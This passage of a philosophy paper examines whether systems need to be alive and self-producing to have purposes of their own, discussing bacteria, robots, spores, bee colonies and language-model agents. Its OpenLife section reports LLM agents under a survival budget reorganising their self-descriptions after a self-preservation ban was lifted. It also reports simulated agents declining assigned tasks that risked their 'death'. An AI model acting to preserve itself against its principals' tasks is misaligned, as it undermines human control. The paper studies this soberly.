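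Adaptivity gives a clearer result. A hurricane approaching land is close to dissipating, but it has no way of detecting this, and the surrounding winds carry it onwards. If it stays in one place, it churns up cold water and weakens itself. This shows that a hurricane isn't an agent but may not show that it has no purpose, since enactivists think a system can have survival as its purpose without being adaptive. To deny the storm a purpose, a theorist who accepts this has to show that it lacks closure.

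Soto and Sonnenschein instead exclude flames because they arise spontaneously, whereas their criterion requires a system to come from an earlier organism. But people often light one candle from another, and coming from an earlier flame doesn't give the new one purposes. The requirement also excludes systems that other proponents want to include. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, counts systems from the protocell upwards as purposive. A protocell is a simple compartment with self-sustaining chemistry, of the kind researchers think came before the first cells. The earliest protocells had no living ancestors, so Soto and Sonnenschein's requirement would exclude them.

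Tomczyk also reports a proposal by the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee that action requires a choice between alternatives, and that anything else is just motion following physical laws. This excludes the flame, but it is hard to see how it admits the bacterium, because the proteins that make *E. coli* tumble also follow the laws of chemistry. Pattee would need to say what kind of choice a cell makes that a flame doesn't, and the answer would probably rely on closure or adaptivity again.

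### Robots that feed themselves

Engineers can build a robot that looks for a wall socket when its battery runs low, and the robot seems to be acting on a need. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, deny that the need is the robot's own, because if the battery runs out, the robot stops until someone recharges it and remains the same robot throughout. They take from Jonas the idea that a machine still exists when it is at rest, whereas an organism must stay active to exist.

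Froese and Ziemke don't think a robot gains purposes of its own when it is given an internal signal for its needs. Domenico Parisi designed a robot with two inputs that stood for hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke accept that the inputs affect what the robot does, but say that talk of its wanting a drink is metaphorical at best. They also use an example from Bourgine and Stewart, an imaginary robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. If the experimenter adds a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table, crossing to the other side counts as failure, but only the experimenter has any stake in it.

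The example works well when the rule exists only in the experimenter's notebook. Froese and Ziemke think it makes no difference if the experimenter builds the rule into the robot, but that is less obvious, because the robot will then turn back at the middle of the table even if the experimenter has gone home. To still call the norm external, Froese and Ziemke must rely on the claim that a system's own norms come from its self-production.

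They also discuss Di Paolo's simulated robots, which did more than they had been programmed to do. The robots moved towards lights and were controlled by artificial neurons. Whenever a neuron's activity left a certain range, its connections changed. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, which made them turn away from the lights. The neurons left their range, the connections changed, and some of the robots learned to approach the lights again. These robots had detected a drift towards a limit and countered it, as adaptivity requires, but Di Paolo had used an artificial evolutionary process to tie that limit to success at finding lights. Froese and Ziemke remark that the neurons could in principle return to their range without the robot finding any lights.

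*Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, gets what it needs from surroundings that hardly change. Froese and Ziemke note that it has little ability to adapt or to act on its environment. On their account, a system must produce itself to have purposes and must be adaptive to make sense of the world, so *Buchnera* would have purposes but little sense of its surroundings. Di Paolo's robots adapt better than *Buchnera* does but have no purposes, because they don't produce themselves.

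The hardest case for Froese and Ziemke is EcoBot-II, a robot that Melhuish and colleagues built to run on microbes that turn raw biomass into electricity. Froese and Ziemke agree with the builders that, even if it could gather enough food to keep the microbes alive and itself moving, it would be a partnership between microbes and a robot, not a robot that produces itself. But they also observe that the robot's foraging and the microbes' survival would depend on each other, forming a precarious, self-sustaining whole. They suggest that this whole might be autonomous even though the robot isn't, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to identify such a system.

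This reasoning would also seem to apply to a robot that finds its own wall sockets, as it did to Nave's electricity control centre, because the robot needs power to search and needs to search to get power. Closure of constraints avoids this result because neither searching nor charging makes the robot's motors and wires. Froese and Ziemke wrote before Montévil and Mossio published their definition of closure, and a defender today would do better to use it.

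### Language-model agents

Applying the individuality condition to a language-model agent requires deciding whether the individual is the set of parameters, which can run on many machines at once and serve thousands of users, or a single run, which ends when its task does. In either case, the agent doesn't make the parameters or the chips that store them. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply all three conditions to models such as ChatGPT in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*. They conclude that a model fails individuality because it isn't the product of its own activity and isn't even directly affected by it. It fails normativity because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and it partly fails asymmetry because it isn't the lasting source of its interaction with the world.

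Two of these findings fit current agents less well than the chatbots of a few years ago. A chatbot waits for a message and replies, but an agent with a long task may take hundreds of steps on its own, so it has a stronger claim to be the source of its activity, at least until the task ends. An agent's activity can also affect the agent itself, since agents often save notes they read later, and reinforcement learning adjusts a model in response to its own attempts. But someone else chose how those attempts are scored, and none of this makes the agent self-producing. The case against the agent therefore rests mainly on individuality and on where its norms come from.

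Jaeger argues that organisms differ from algorithms in three ways. Organisms make themselves. Unlike computers, they don't separate software from hardware. And they live in what he calls a "large world", where problems are poorly defined and information is scarce or misleading, whereas an algorithm's world consists of well-defined data.

Only the claim about self-making is the life-based criterion. Jaeger's point about hardware and software is closely related to it. In a cell, enzymes read the DNA, which contains the instructions for making those enzymes, whereas a program doesn't build the processor that runs it. The claim about the large world concerns what algorithms can do. Even if it is right, it doesn't show whether their goals are their own, and a very capable system could fail Jaeger's test of self-making as easily as a weak one.

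Jaeger also says that an algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else. He allows that a language model's makers specify its task only indirectly, but he thinks they still specify it, and that the task is to find patterns in text and continue it. But acting for someone else doesn't rule out having purposes of one's own. A sheepdog has its own purposes even though it herds sheep for a farmer who may have bred and trained it to do so. Jaeger would presumably answer that the dog, unlike the algorithm, keeps itself alive, so his argument again depends on self-making.

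Soto and Sonnenschein ask who would judge whether an AI system had succeeded, the system itself or its creator. The question is fair, but it doesn't favour either side. When an agent responds to a failed test, something in it is already evaluating the result, but whether the standard is the agent's own remains in dispute.

These writers agree about today's AI systems, but they disagree about what it would take to change their minds:

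- Froese and Ziemke think that engineers would have to stop designing agents and instead design conditions in which an agent could produce itself. They call this the hard problem of enactive AI. Artificial evolution isn't enough, they say, because the designer still specifies the things that evolve. The same objection applies to training, since engineers choose the network before training begins.
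- Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.
- Soto and Sonnenschein's insistence on the materials of living things leaves very little room for any artefact.

They also disagree about simulations. Ikegami and Suzuki simulated a cell with a membrane that constantly breaks and repairs itself. The membrane breaks and mends more often on the side facing away from food, so the cell creeps towards the food. Froese and Ziemke call this a minimal model of how a system's goals can be its own, but they note that enactivists are divided over whether a simulated self-producing system really produces itself. Jaeger thinks that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. If a simulated cell did count, software could have purposes without a chemical body, but a language model still wouldn't qualify because it doesn't simulate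 its own production.

An agent that earned money online to pay for its servers would be a stronger candidate than today's agents, because its work and its computing would sustain each other. If such a loop between processes were enough, as it seems to be for the successful EcoBot, the agent would have some claim to purposes of its own. Closure of constraints would still exclude it, because chip factories and technicians would be maintaining its hardware. The chips are the lasting structure that channels the agent's activity, so they correspond to a cell's enzymes and membrane, which the cell makes itself. The agent's defenders could point out that a bacterium also depends on sugar it didn't make, but sugar passes through the cell as fuel and raw material.

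### Groups and colonies

Tomczyk argues that an agent doesn't need to be alive, using examples of systems that include living things. In one, a person works so closely with a device, such as a smartphone, that each step depends on the one before and it is hard to separate the person's contribution from the device's. She argues that the person and the device together meet all three conditions, although the pair is not a living thing. By the same reasoning, a programmer and a language-model agent working together might count as one agent. But Tomczyk accepts that these pairs meet the conditions because of the human, so her examples show that a system can have purposes without being alive as a whole, but not that purposes can arise where nothing is alive.

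She reaches a similar conclusion about human groups, but John Mingers has argued against calling such groups autopoietic, because an autopoietic system makes its own components and a company or a club doesn't make its members. People also come and go, and belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating acts of communication, not people, as a group's components, with each act giving rise to more. Mingers replied that Luhmann never explained how communications could produce one another without people doing the communicating.

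A honeybee colony avoids Mingers's objection because it does make its members. The queen lays the eggs, and workers feed the larvae, build the comb and turn away strangers at the entrance. Workers live for only a few weeks in summer, but the colony can last for years by replacing them. It also regulates the temperature of its brood, which workers cool by bringing in water and fanning their wings, and warm by shivering. The colony is precarious, makes its own parts, acts on its surroundings and responds to threats to its survival, so it seems to meet every condition.

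Proponents nonetheless disagree about groups. Varela extended his general notion of autonomy to social systems, but he objected to calling institutions autopoietic. Soto and Sonnenschein, who attribute agency only to cells, say that an ecosystem has none even though it contains many agents. An ecosystem is less tightly organised than a bee colony, though, so excluding ecosystems doesn't settle whether colonies qualify. If a colony counts, it can have purposes that conflict with those of its members. A worker that dies stinging an intruder has failed by its own norm of survival, but it may have helped the colony survive.

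Colonies also raise the question of where a system's boundaries lie. Fred Cummins objected that the kitten in Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's example fails asymmetry only if an observer treats it and its mother as separate systems. If the cat family is one system, the movement comes from inside that system. Tomczyk accepts the objection and concludes that an agent's boundaries depend partly on the observer's interests. That would weaken the claim that a system has its purposes regardless of the observer.

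Montévil and Mossio's definition could be used to resist this conclusion. It requires that a closed set of constraints not split into two closed sets, and a cat family does split, because the mother's body and the kitten's each maintain themselves. But taken literally, this rule excludes too much. A bee's body also maintains itself, so a colony would split into bees, and a bee would split into cells that make their own enzymes and membranes. Defenders of the definition need a looser rule that counts an animal as one system even though each of its cells is one too, and any such rule will probably admit the colony as well. An animal's parts depend on one another much more closely than a cat and her kitten do, so the boundary isn't just a matter of an observer's interests. But there may be no sharp point at which a group becomes a single system.

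### Viruses and spores

The criterion excludes viruses more easily. A bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, consists of genetic material inside a protein shell. Outside a cell it has no metabolism. It decays but does nothing to counter the decay, so it isn't precarious. Inside *E. coli*, the cell's ribosomes build the proteins for new viruses. In Montévil and Mossio's terms, the virus depends on the ribosomes but not the reverse, so the two don't form a closed set. Soto and Sonnenschein also exclude viruses. They grant that a virus seems to pursue its own preservation when it uses a host to make copies, but say that it lacks the organisation to produce such behaviour by itself.

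A dormant spore looks a lot like a virus particle, but it comes from a bacterium and can become one again. When the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* runs short of food, it can build a second cell inside itself, give the new cell a tough coat and dry out its interior. The outer cell then breaks open and dies. The spore hardly metabolises and can survive for years in conditions that would kill a growing cell. When nutrients return, it takes up water and germinates into an active bacterium.

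Froese and Ziemke write that when a living being ceases its operations, "it also ceases to be a living being". Nave's contrast between a cell and the control centre depends on the same idea. The claim is true of a growing *E. coli* but not of a spore, which can stop for years and then start again, much as the control centre does after a blackout.

In 2022, Kikuchi and colleagues reported in *Science* that dormant spores combine signals over time, which makes it harder to argue that a dormant spore is simply inert and does nothing that needs explaining in terms of purposes. They exposed thousands of *B. subtilis* spores to nutrient pulses too short to make many of them germinate. The pulses led spores that stayed dormant to release some of their stored potassium ions, which changed their electrical potential in steps. The more a spore had released, the closer it was to germinating. In effect,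 the spore's ion level recorded its recent exposure to nutrients. This used only ions that the spore already had when it became dormant, and it didn't require the spore to start up its metabolism.

This behaviour can succeed or fail. A spore may starve if it germinates at the first trace of food, and it will miss its chance to grow if it never germinates. But the spore isn't maintaining itself by what it does, so a strict version of the criterion implies that its responses serve no purpose of its own. Any purpose would have to belong to something else, most obviously the cell that built the spore, which could be compared to a person who set an alarm clock before dying. Unlike an alarm clock, though, a spore becomes a bacterium like the one that made it. It seems odd to say that the waiting served only the dead cell's purpose when the bacterium that benefits is the spore itself, a few hours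 later.

The alternative is to count a capacity for self-maintenance as well as its exercise. Some proponents have moved in this direction. Jaeger says that an organism must maintain closure throughout its life cycle, and Montévil and Mossio hold that no snapshot of a cell can show closure. Over the whole cycle, a growing cell builds the spore's coat and its proteins, and the spore later provides the machinery from which a new growing cell starts. Damage to the spore's DNA still builds up slowly, and the spore can repair it only after it starts to germinate. On this view, the spore is a stage in a self-maintaining process that has slowed almost to a stop.

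The capacity has to be fairly specific, or almost anything would qualify. A skilled chemist might be able to assemble a set of purified chemicals into a living cell, but that doesn't give the chemicals purposes. A reasonable rule is that the system's existing structure must be enough to restart its self-production once ordinary conditions such as water and food return. Spores pass, and so do frozen bacteria that recover when they thaw. A virus fails because it never produces itself, even inside a host. A stored language model also fails, because restoring its power would make it compute again but wouldn't make it produce itself.

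Defenders can therefore credit spores with purposes without crediting viruses or today's AI systems. But they have to give up the requirement, which Jonas and later Froese and Ziemke thought essential, that a system with purposes act at every moment to stay in existence. On the revised version, a system can have purposes for years while doing almost nothing to keep itself going. Precariousness then belongs to the life cycle as a whole, not necessarily to the system in its present state.

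## What precariousness explains about behaviour

Receptors, CheY and motors account for the runs and tumbles of *E. coli*. Defenders of the life-based criterion can accept this and still hold that the bacterium swims towards sugar because it has to keep rebuilding itself. A common test in the philosophy of science, developed at length in James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), makes that "because" precise. A factor explains a behaviour if changing the factor, while holding everything else fixed, changes the behaviour. Opening a window cools a room, so the open window helps to explain the temperature. The colour of the window frame does not, because repainting it leaves the temperature unchanged.

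The test only works on a definite question, and we can ask several about a single behaviour. When a dog drinks, we can ask why dogs are disposed to drink, why this dog drinks more on hot days, and what made it start drinking just now. Precariousness, the tendency of a system's parts to run down without the activity of the whole, might answer one of these questions and not the others.

Precariousness is also different from a shortage of energy. A well-fed bacterium is still precarious, because its proteins keep decaying. A torch with a flat battery is short of energy but not precarious, because its parts do not depend on its shining to stay intact.

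### Adler's experiments

In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler investigated whether *E. coli* bacteria swim towards a chemical because they can metabolise it. He put a thin glass tube containing the chemical into a suspension of the bacteria and later counted how many had swum inside. If metabolism explained the behaviour, the bacteria should have swum towards nutrients but not towards chemicals they couldn't use.

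Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, list the findings that Adler published in 1969:

- Some chemicals that the bacteria metabolise extensively do not attract them.
- Some chemicals that they cannot metabolise do attract them.
- Chemicals go on attracting them when another usable food is already present.
- Chemicals with similar structures compete with one another as attractants, but chemicals with unrelated structures do not.
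- Some mutants no longer swim towards a chemical that they can still metabolise.

Adler's example of a nutrient that did not attract the bacteria was glycerol. Fucose attracts them but is useless to them. It resembles the sugar galactose closely enough to bind to the same receptor, and *Control of the receptor for galactose taxis in Salmonella typhimurium*, a study of a related bacterium, describes it as a non-metabolisable analogue of galactose. Adler's laboratory later found that two amino acid analogues, α-aminoisobutyrate and α-methylaspartate, also attract the cell, although it can hardly oxidise them.

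The cell swims towards galactose, which feeds it, and also towards fucose, which fits the same receptor but does not feed it. When the receptor is changed, as in the mutants, the cell does not swim towards the attractant, even though the food value is the same. By the test, the receptor rather than the nourishment explains the cell's immediate behaviour. Adler concluded that extensive metabolism of an attractant is neither required nor sufficient for chemotaxis, and most research over the following decades took this for granted.

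### Bacteria that respond to their own energy supply

Adler's conclusion was too general, even for *E. coli*. In *Glycerol elicits energy taxis of Escherichia coli and Salmonella typhimurium*, Zhulin, Rowsell and colleagues (1997) found that glycerol does attract the bacterium, at concentrations as low as a millionth of a mole per litre. The cells responded only if they could metabolise it. When the researchers also supplied lactate, which kept the cells' energy production going without glycerol, the attraction disappeared.

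This is almost exactly the experiment that the test calls for, because the glycerol outside the cell was the same with and without lactate, while the state of the cell differed. According to *Negative chemotaxis of Ligilactobacillus agilis BKN88 against gut-derived substances*, a study of a gut bacterium, *E. coli* monitors its own energy production through two receptors, Aer and Tsr, which respond to the flow of electrons that powers the cell and to the difference in charge and acidity across its membrane. The circuit that tracks sugar outside the cell is therefore only part of what steers the cell.

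In some other species, steering that depends on metabolism dominates. Egbert and colleagues cite work on the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, which is not attracted to chemicals that resemble its food but that it cannot use. If a researcher blocks the metabolism of one attractant, the bacterium stops responding to that attractant but still responds to the others. If it already has one usable food, it ignores all the others tested.

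These results show that a cell's condition can explain how its behaviour changes when circumstances change, but not that precariousness explains it. Lactate altered the cell's energy supply but did nothing to stop its proteins from decaying. The robot that looks for a socket when its battery runs low would pass the same test, but defenders of the life-based criterion deny that it has purposes of its own.

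Precariousness more plausibly explains why bacteria have these dispositions in the first place. *Metabolic Value Chemoattractants Are Preferentially Recognized at Broad Ligand Range Chemoreceptor* describes a receptor in *Pseudomonas putida* that responds to compounds related to benzoate. The receptor works separately from metabolism, as in Adler's picture, and it binds compounds that the cell cannot use, but it binds the useful ones more tightly. Of fifteen closely related compounds, only one supported growth, and it occupied half the receptors at a concentration of about 7 micromolar, compared with an average of 63 for the others. The likely reason is natural selection, since ancestors whose receptors favoured usable compounds would have left more descendants.

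If so, the ancestors' need for food explains the receptor's preference, and the present cell's need plays no part. A cell that somehow stopped needing food would keep the same receptors. Selection can also favour detecting things other than food. According to *Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides*, *E. coli* detects signalling molecules such as indole as well as sugars and amino acids.

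The present cell does contribute to the disposition, because it has to keep making its receptors. If it stopped, they would eventually wear out and the disposition would disappear. But it is the cell's self-production that sustains the disposition here, and precariousness only explains why self-production has to continue. Receptors that never wore out would support the same swimming without any upkeep.

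### A simulated cell steered by its metabolism

Egbert and colleagues wanted to know how much behaviour a cell could get from its metabolism alone. They distinguished three ways metabolism and chemotaxis can relate. In metabolism-independent chemotaxis, metabolism builds the receptors and motors but has no further influence on what they do in the short run. In metabolism-dependent chemotaxis, the cell's energy state also affects the signals from the receptors to the motors. They modelled the third type, metabolism-based chemotaxis, using a simulated cell that had no receptors. A product of the cell's metabolism acted directly on its movement.

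The metabolism was a single loop. A catalyst used a source of energy to turn raw material into more of the catalyst, and the catalyst decayed. The more catalyst a cell contained, the more likely it was to tumble. A starving cell therefore ran and tumbled at random across its surroundings, while a thriving one tumbled so often that it stayed where it was. Egbert and colleagues placed 100 such cells in an even grid on a square 200 units wide and ran several experiments:

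- With food concentrated in one place, the cells gathered there.
- With a second food spread evenly everywhere, at half the peak concentration of the first, the cells mostly stayed where they were. They no longer gathered at the richer source.
- With a different food in each of two corners, the cells gathered in both. When the researchers added a chemical that blocked the use of one food, the cells left that corner and stayed in the other.
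- With food everywhere and a poison concentrated in one place, the cells moved away from the poison.
- With a food that the cells could use only after picking up a second ingredient elsewhere, the food attracted only the cells that had already found the ingredient.

In a last experiment the cells faced two gradients and a poison at once, and they collected where the combination suited their metabolism best. The second, third and fourth results match behaviour seen in real bacteria. The response to poison is the most striking, because the cells had nothing that could detect it. Where the poison slowed their metabolism they tumbled less, so they ran until they were out of it. To do the same, a receptor-based cell would need a receptor that happened to bind the poison.

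The real bacterium *E. coli* may have a mechanism like this. Fumarate, which cells produce when they break down food, acts directly on its flagellar motor and makes tumbles more likely. *E. coli* that lack most of the usual signalling proteins can still perform limited chemotaxis. When Egbert and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested whether bacteria use fumarate to navigate.

The model's design made the behaviour easier to produce. The researchers chose its constants by hand to get the effects that interested them, swimming used none of the cells' energy, and the food never ran out. They also concede that the chemotaxis did not strictly require the loop in which the catalyst makes more of itself. A simple reaction that turned food into a product that promoted tumbling would have reproduced much of the behaviour. This matters a good deal for the life-based criterion, because it means that much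 of the behaviour does not depend on self-production.

### Establishing a norm and following one

A cell's metabolism might matter in another way, by setting the standard for its behaviour and not by causing it. The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem distinguished between establishing a norm and following one. Barandiaran and Egbert gave this distinction a mathematical form using an even simpler cell. Let A be the amount of the cell's own material and F the concentration of food around it. A changes over time as follows:

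dA/dt = ½·F·A² − 0.075·A³ − A

The first term is growth, in which existing material turns food into more material. The second is the reverse reaction, and the third is decay.

Suppose that F stays at 1.4. A cell with 1 unit of material grows by 0.7 and loses a total of 1.075, so it shrinks until nothing is left. A cell with 3 units grows by 6.3 and loses a total of 5.025, so it gains material until it levels off at about 7.57 units. A cell must start with more than about 1.76 units to survive. If F is below about 1.1, every cell dies, however large it is to begin with.

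These outcomes divide the possible states of a living cell into regions:

- In the viable region, the cell will survive if its surroundings stay as they are.
- In the precarious region, it will die unless its food supply increases.
- In the terminal region, it is still alive but no increase in food can come fast enough to save it. A membrane, for example, lets food in only at a limited rate.

"Precarious" has a narrower sense here than in Di Paolo and Thompson's definition, which also covers a cell in the viable region because its material still decays.

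Barandiaran and Egbert then ask how much the food supply would have to rise, at each point in the precarious region, to bring the cell back to safety in time. They call the full set of these increases the normative field. The increases vary because the food a cell needs depends on how much material it has. Under the equation, a cell with 1 unit of material needs F to exceed 2.15 before it stops shrinking, and one with half a unit needs F to exceed about 4.1. The field therefore provides degrees of better and worse, which survival alone does not. The boundaries follow from the rates at which the cell makes and loses material, and were not put in by hand.

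This is how the cell establishes a norm. It follows the norm when its behaviour has an effect in line with the field, so in this model it follows the norm by swimming towards more food and breaks it by swimming away. Barandiaran and Egbert gave the cell a run-and-tumble mechanism with some random error and tracked three examples. One swerved away from the food twice and survived. Another drifted the wrong way at first, then climbed the gradient correctly but too slowly, and died. A cell can therefore follow its norm and still die, as one would expect of a genuine standard.

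The norm does not affect how the cell swims, however. The swimming mechanism responds only to changes in F, not to A. If the rate of decay doubles, the lowest food level at which any cell can survive rises from about 1.1 to about 1.55. A large cell at F = 1.4 goes from safe to dying, but its swimming stays the same. If the decay rate drops to zero, any cell with any food settles at a stable size. The precarious region disappears, and the normative field with it, but the cell climbs the gradient as before.

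Barandiaran and Egbert recognise this, writing that norms are not mechanisms and that it makes no sense to credit them with any causal effect. They also say that a cell like theirs may not count as a full agent, because it follows its norm blindly. Their remedy is to make the behaviour depend on A as well as F, so that the process that creates the norm also influences what the cell does.

Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared cells that do this with cells that don't. He used a similar metabolism, but his cells could also die by growing so large that they burst. He gave each cell one of four rules for regulating its food supply and searched for the settings that made each rule work best.

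| What the cell responds to | What it does | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Food outside the cell | Moves towards a fixed level of food | Some depleted cells leave rich surroundings that would have saved them |
| Amount of its own material | Seeks food when it has too little, avoids food when it has too much | Some cells gather food for too long and burst |
| Rate at which its material is growing or shrinking | Seeks food when shrinking, avoids food when growing | Survives from more starting points than either rule above, but often ends up close to death |
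| Growth rate when depleted, food outside otherwise | Switches between two rules | Survives from the most starting points, and usually ends up well away from death |

The rule that ignored metabolism did better than the one that responded only to the amount of material, so monitoring its own condition doesn't automatically give a cell an advantage. Egbert notes that their ranking might change with other constants. He is more confident that neither rule can always succeed alone, because the right move depends on both the food and the cell's state.

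Three of these four cells act differently in the same surroundings when their condition changes, because the rule each one follows responds to that condition. A cell that responds to the amount of its material would act the same whether or not the material was decaying if an experimenter held that amount constant. Precariousness explains why the cell has to search for food again and again, since the amount keeps falling when no one holds it constant.

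### Learning from bodily need

Many animals can also acquire new dispositions, and need may affect what they learn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides how much reward each outcome brings. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014 that animals derive the reward from the state of the body. Their theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, assigns each bodily quantity a set-point, the level at which the body tries to keep it. The further the quantity is from the set-point, the greater the animal's drive D. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

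reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the set-point is 10, the drive is the squared distance from it, and a meal raises the level by 2. For an animal at 4, the meal reduces the drive from 36 to 16, so the reward is 20. At 8, the reward is only 4. At 10, the meal pushes the animal past its set-point, and the reward is −4. An ordinary learner with a fixed reward for food would value all three meals equally.

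Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an animal maximising this kind of reward is thereby keeping its body stable. Reinforcement learners usually discount the future, multiplying each later reward by a further factor γ between 0 and 1. If D₀ is the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives that follow, the discounted rewards add up to:

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, so it can get more reward only by keeping the later drives small. Without discounting (γ = 1), every term cancels except the first and last drives, so the animal would be indifferent between a short route back to its set-point and a long, dangerous one.

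Experiments on animals support the idea that need can alter behaviour directly. Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. When drugs then made the rats severely short of sodium, they went straight to the lever and nibbled it, although they had never tasted the salt in that condition. The lever and the rats' past experience of it had not changed, so their need for sodium explains the difference.

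In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, though, a need is a distance from a set-point, and nothing makes the set-point match what the body requires. A programmer could give a simulated animal a set-point that would kill a real one, and the simulated animal would learn to defend that level just as well. In the theory, animals also estimate a food's effect on them from its taste and smell, before they digest it. That would explain why rats work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, much as *E. coli* swims towards fucose.

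Homeostatic learners still have bodies, or at least numbers that represent them, but these need not be related to how well they learn. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio thought that an artificial system should have more at stake. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) illustrates their question "Whose goals?" with a machine that succeeds at its designer's task of recognising threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten.

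In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested neural networks that risked damaging their own ability to learn if they misclassified images. The images showed handwritten digits or clothing. Some raised the learning rate of a network's artificial neurons, which determines how much its connections change after each example, and others lowered it. Man and colleagues compared these networks with ordinary ones while changing which labels went with which images. The vulnerable networks adapted better, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

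By the test, the link between a network's performance and its functioning explains part of how it adapts. But the benefit may come from the variable learning rate rather than the risk. Fast learning helps when old associations have become useless, and engineers often adjust learning rates for this reason. An experiment could test this by recording the learning rates of a vulnerable network and imposing the same sequence on a network whose performance did not affect its learning rates. If the second network adapted equally well, the risk would have contributed only a good schedule of learning rates. Even the vulnerable network can lose only its ability to learn, since it would continue to classify images, though badly, as long as someone supplied electricity.

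### Agents that have to pay their way

A further step is to make a system's running depend on what it does. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried this with six agents built on language models. Two used Claude, two Gemini, one GPT and one Gemma, which ran locally. Each had a long-term memory, internet access and no assigned task. Every use of the model cost money from a budget that began at $600, and an agent that exhausted it counted as dead. The researchers had followed the agents for about twelve weeks by mid-June 2026.

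None of the agents earned enough to keep going before its money ran out, and from 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had compiled and put on sale. Masumori and colleagues observe that language models can competently solve problems they are given but are much weaker at finding the problems they would have to solve to stay in operation.

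The budget seems to have affected the agents' behaviour. At first the software woke one agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily money on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote the file describing who it is, adding a greeting to the next self that would wake up and read it. Masumori and colleagues take this as evidence that a survival crisis can lead an agent to reorganise its self-description. That reading rests on one episode, and there was no comparison agent with the same history and plenty of money.

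An edit to the agents' instructions is an obvious alternative explanation for the largest change in their behaviour. The software on which the researchers built OpenLife included an instruction that agents had no goals of their own and must not pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers deleted that instruction and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. The share of messages that agents sent unprompted then rose steeply. The researchers describe the project as an observational study. They made other changes during the same period, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate emergent behaviour from the effects of the new wording.

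An earlier simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025) provides a controlled comparison. Language-model agents gathered energy on a grid and died if they ran out. Agents told to fetch treasure always complied when the route was safe, but only 33% of the time when it crossed a lethal poison zone. The risk of death therefore explains a change in the agents' behaviour, but this doesn't show that the risk gave them their reluctance to die. Language models learn from text in which people and animals nearly always avoid death, and they would bring that pattern to the simulation.

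An OpenLife agent also learns about its budget by reading a number. If the researchers lowered the number but left the account full, the agent would presumably start to economise. If they emptied the account but left the number high, it would spend freely until it stopped running. A drug can mislead a rat about its need for salt in much the same way. In animals and machines alike, the actual danger explains what a system does at a given moment only through some sign of that danger inside it.

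### Simulated danger and real danger

A simulated risk can produce the same behaviour as a real one, as long as it gives the same signs. Two robots might each look for a socket when a gauge is low. One runs on a battery, and the other runs on mains electricity while a program lowers its gauge at the same rate. The robots behave identically while the readings match.

Enactivists can reasonably reply that the readings won't always match. A programmer's gauge falls only for reasons the programmer thought of. If the second robot's wiring corrodes, its gauge will still read full, whereas a living cell declines whenever anything disrupts its production of itself, including things that neither it nor its ancestors have ever met. In Egbert and colleagues' experiment with the poison, the cells had no receptor for the danger but escaped it because it affected the process that controlled their movement.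 Barandiaran and Egbert similarly argue that behaviour can respond to a cell's own norms only if the limits of survival come from the cell's own dynamics rather than being imposed from outside. OpenLife's rule about death was imposed from outside, and the researchers could suspend its effects by paying an allowance, but they could not have stopped a bacterium's proteins from decaying by deciding to.

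The difference is real, but it is not the difference between living and non-living things, or even between real and simulated ones. Egbert and colleagues' cells existed only in a computer, yet they fled the poison because one process produced both the risk and the behaviour. A robot could be designed on the same principle without producing any of its own parts. If its motors slowed as its circuits overheated, and it searched for shade whenever its motors slowed, it would respond to any cause of overheating, whether or not its designers had foreseen it. Sims thinks that machines could have something like an organism's concern for itself if they had processes that functioned similarly, even if those processes were not the ones living things use.

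Enactivists can also reply that precariousness is meant to determine what counts as success, not to compete with CheY as a cause of tumbles. The receptor plays the same part whether *E. coli* swims towards galactose or fucose. One swim counts as a success and the other as a mistake only because of what the cell needs to keep rebuilding itself. Barandiaran and Egbert's norms are of this kind, since they are facts about what would happen to the cell under various conditions.

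This reply is consistent with all the experiments, but if a norm has no effect on what a cell does, then watching the cell's behaviour cannot show whether it has one, however flexible or persistent the behaviour is. A biologist would have to look at how the cell maintains itself and then argue that maintaining itself is a kind of success. That argument would still have to show that what keeps a cell going is good for the cell.

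## Whether self-maintenance makes things good or bad for a system

Defenders of the life-based criterion argue that food is good for *E. coli* because without it the bacterium stops rebuilding itself and dies. But this dependence is a fact of chemistry, and it doesn't by itself justify a judgement of value. A traffic jam would cease to exist without cars, but nobody thinks that adding cars is good for the jam.

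Everyday judgement treats living things differently from traffic jams. Fertiliser is good for a dandelion even when the gardener wants it dead, so the benefit can't come from her interests. Oil is good for an engine only because somebody wants the engine to run. The dandelion is probably the best ordinary evidence that something without feelings can do well or badly in its own right. But it is weak evidence for a theory, because people also say that a dry wind is good for a wildfire.

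The mathematics of norms doesn't settle whether self-maintenance makes things good or bad for a system either. Barandiaran and Egbert worked out how much more food a declining cell would need to survive, and they counted swimming towards food as following the cell's norm. From the same equation they could have worked out how much less food would kill a thriving cell, and counted swimming away from food as following the norm. To prefer the first reading, they have to assume that the cell's activity is for surviving.

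### Avoiding death and valuing life

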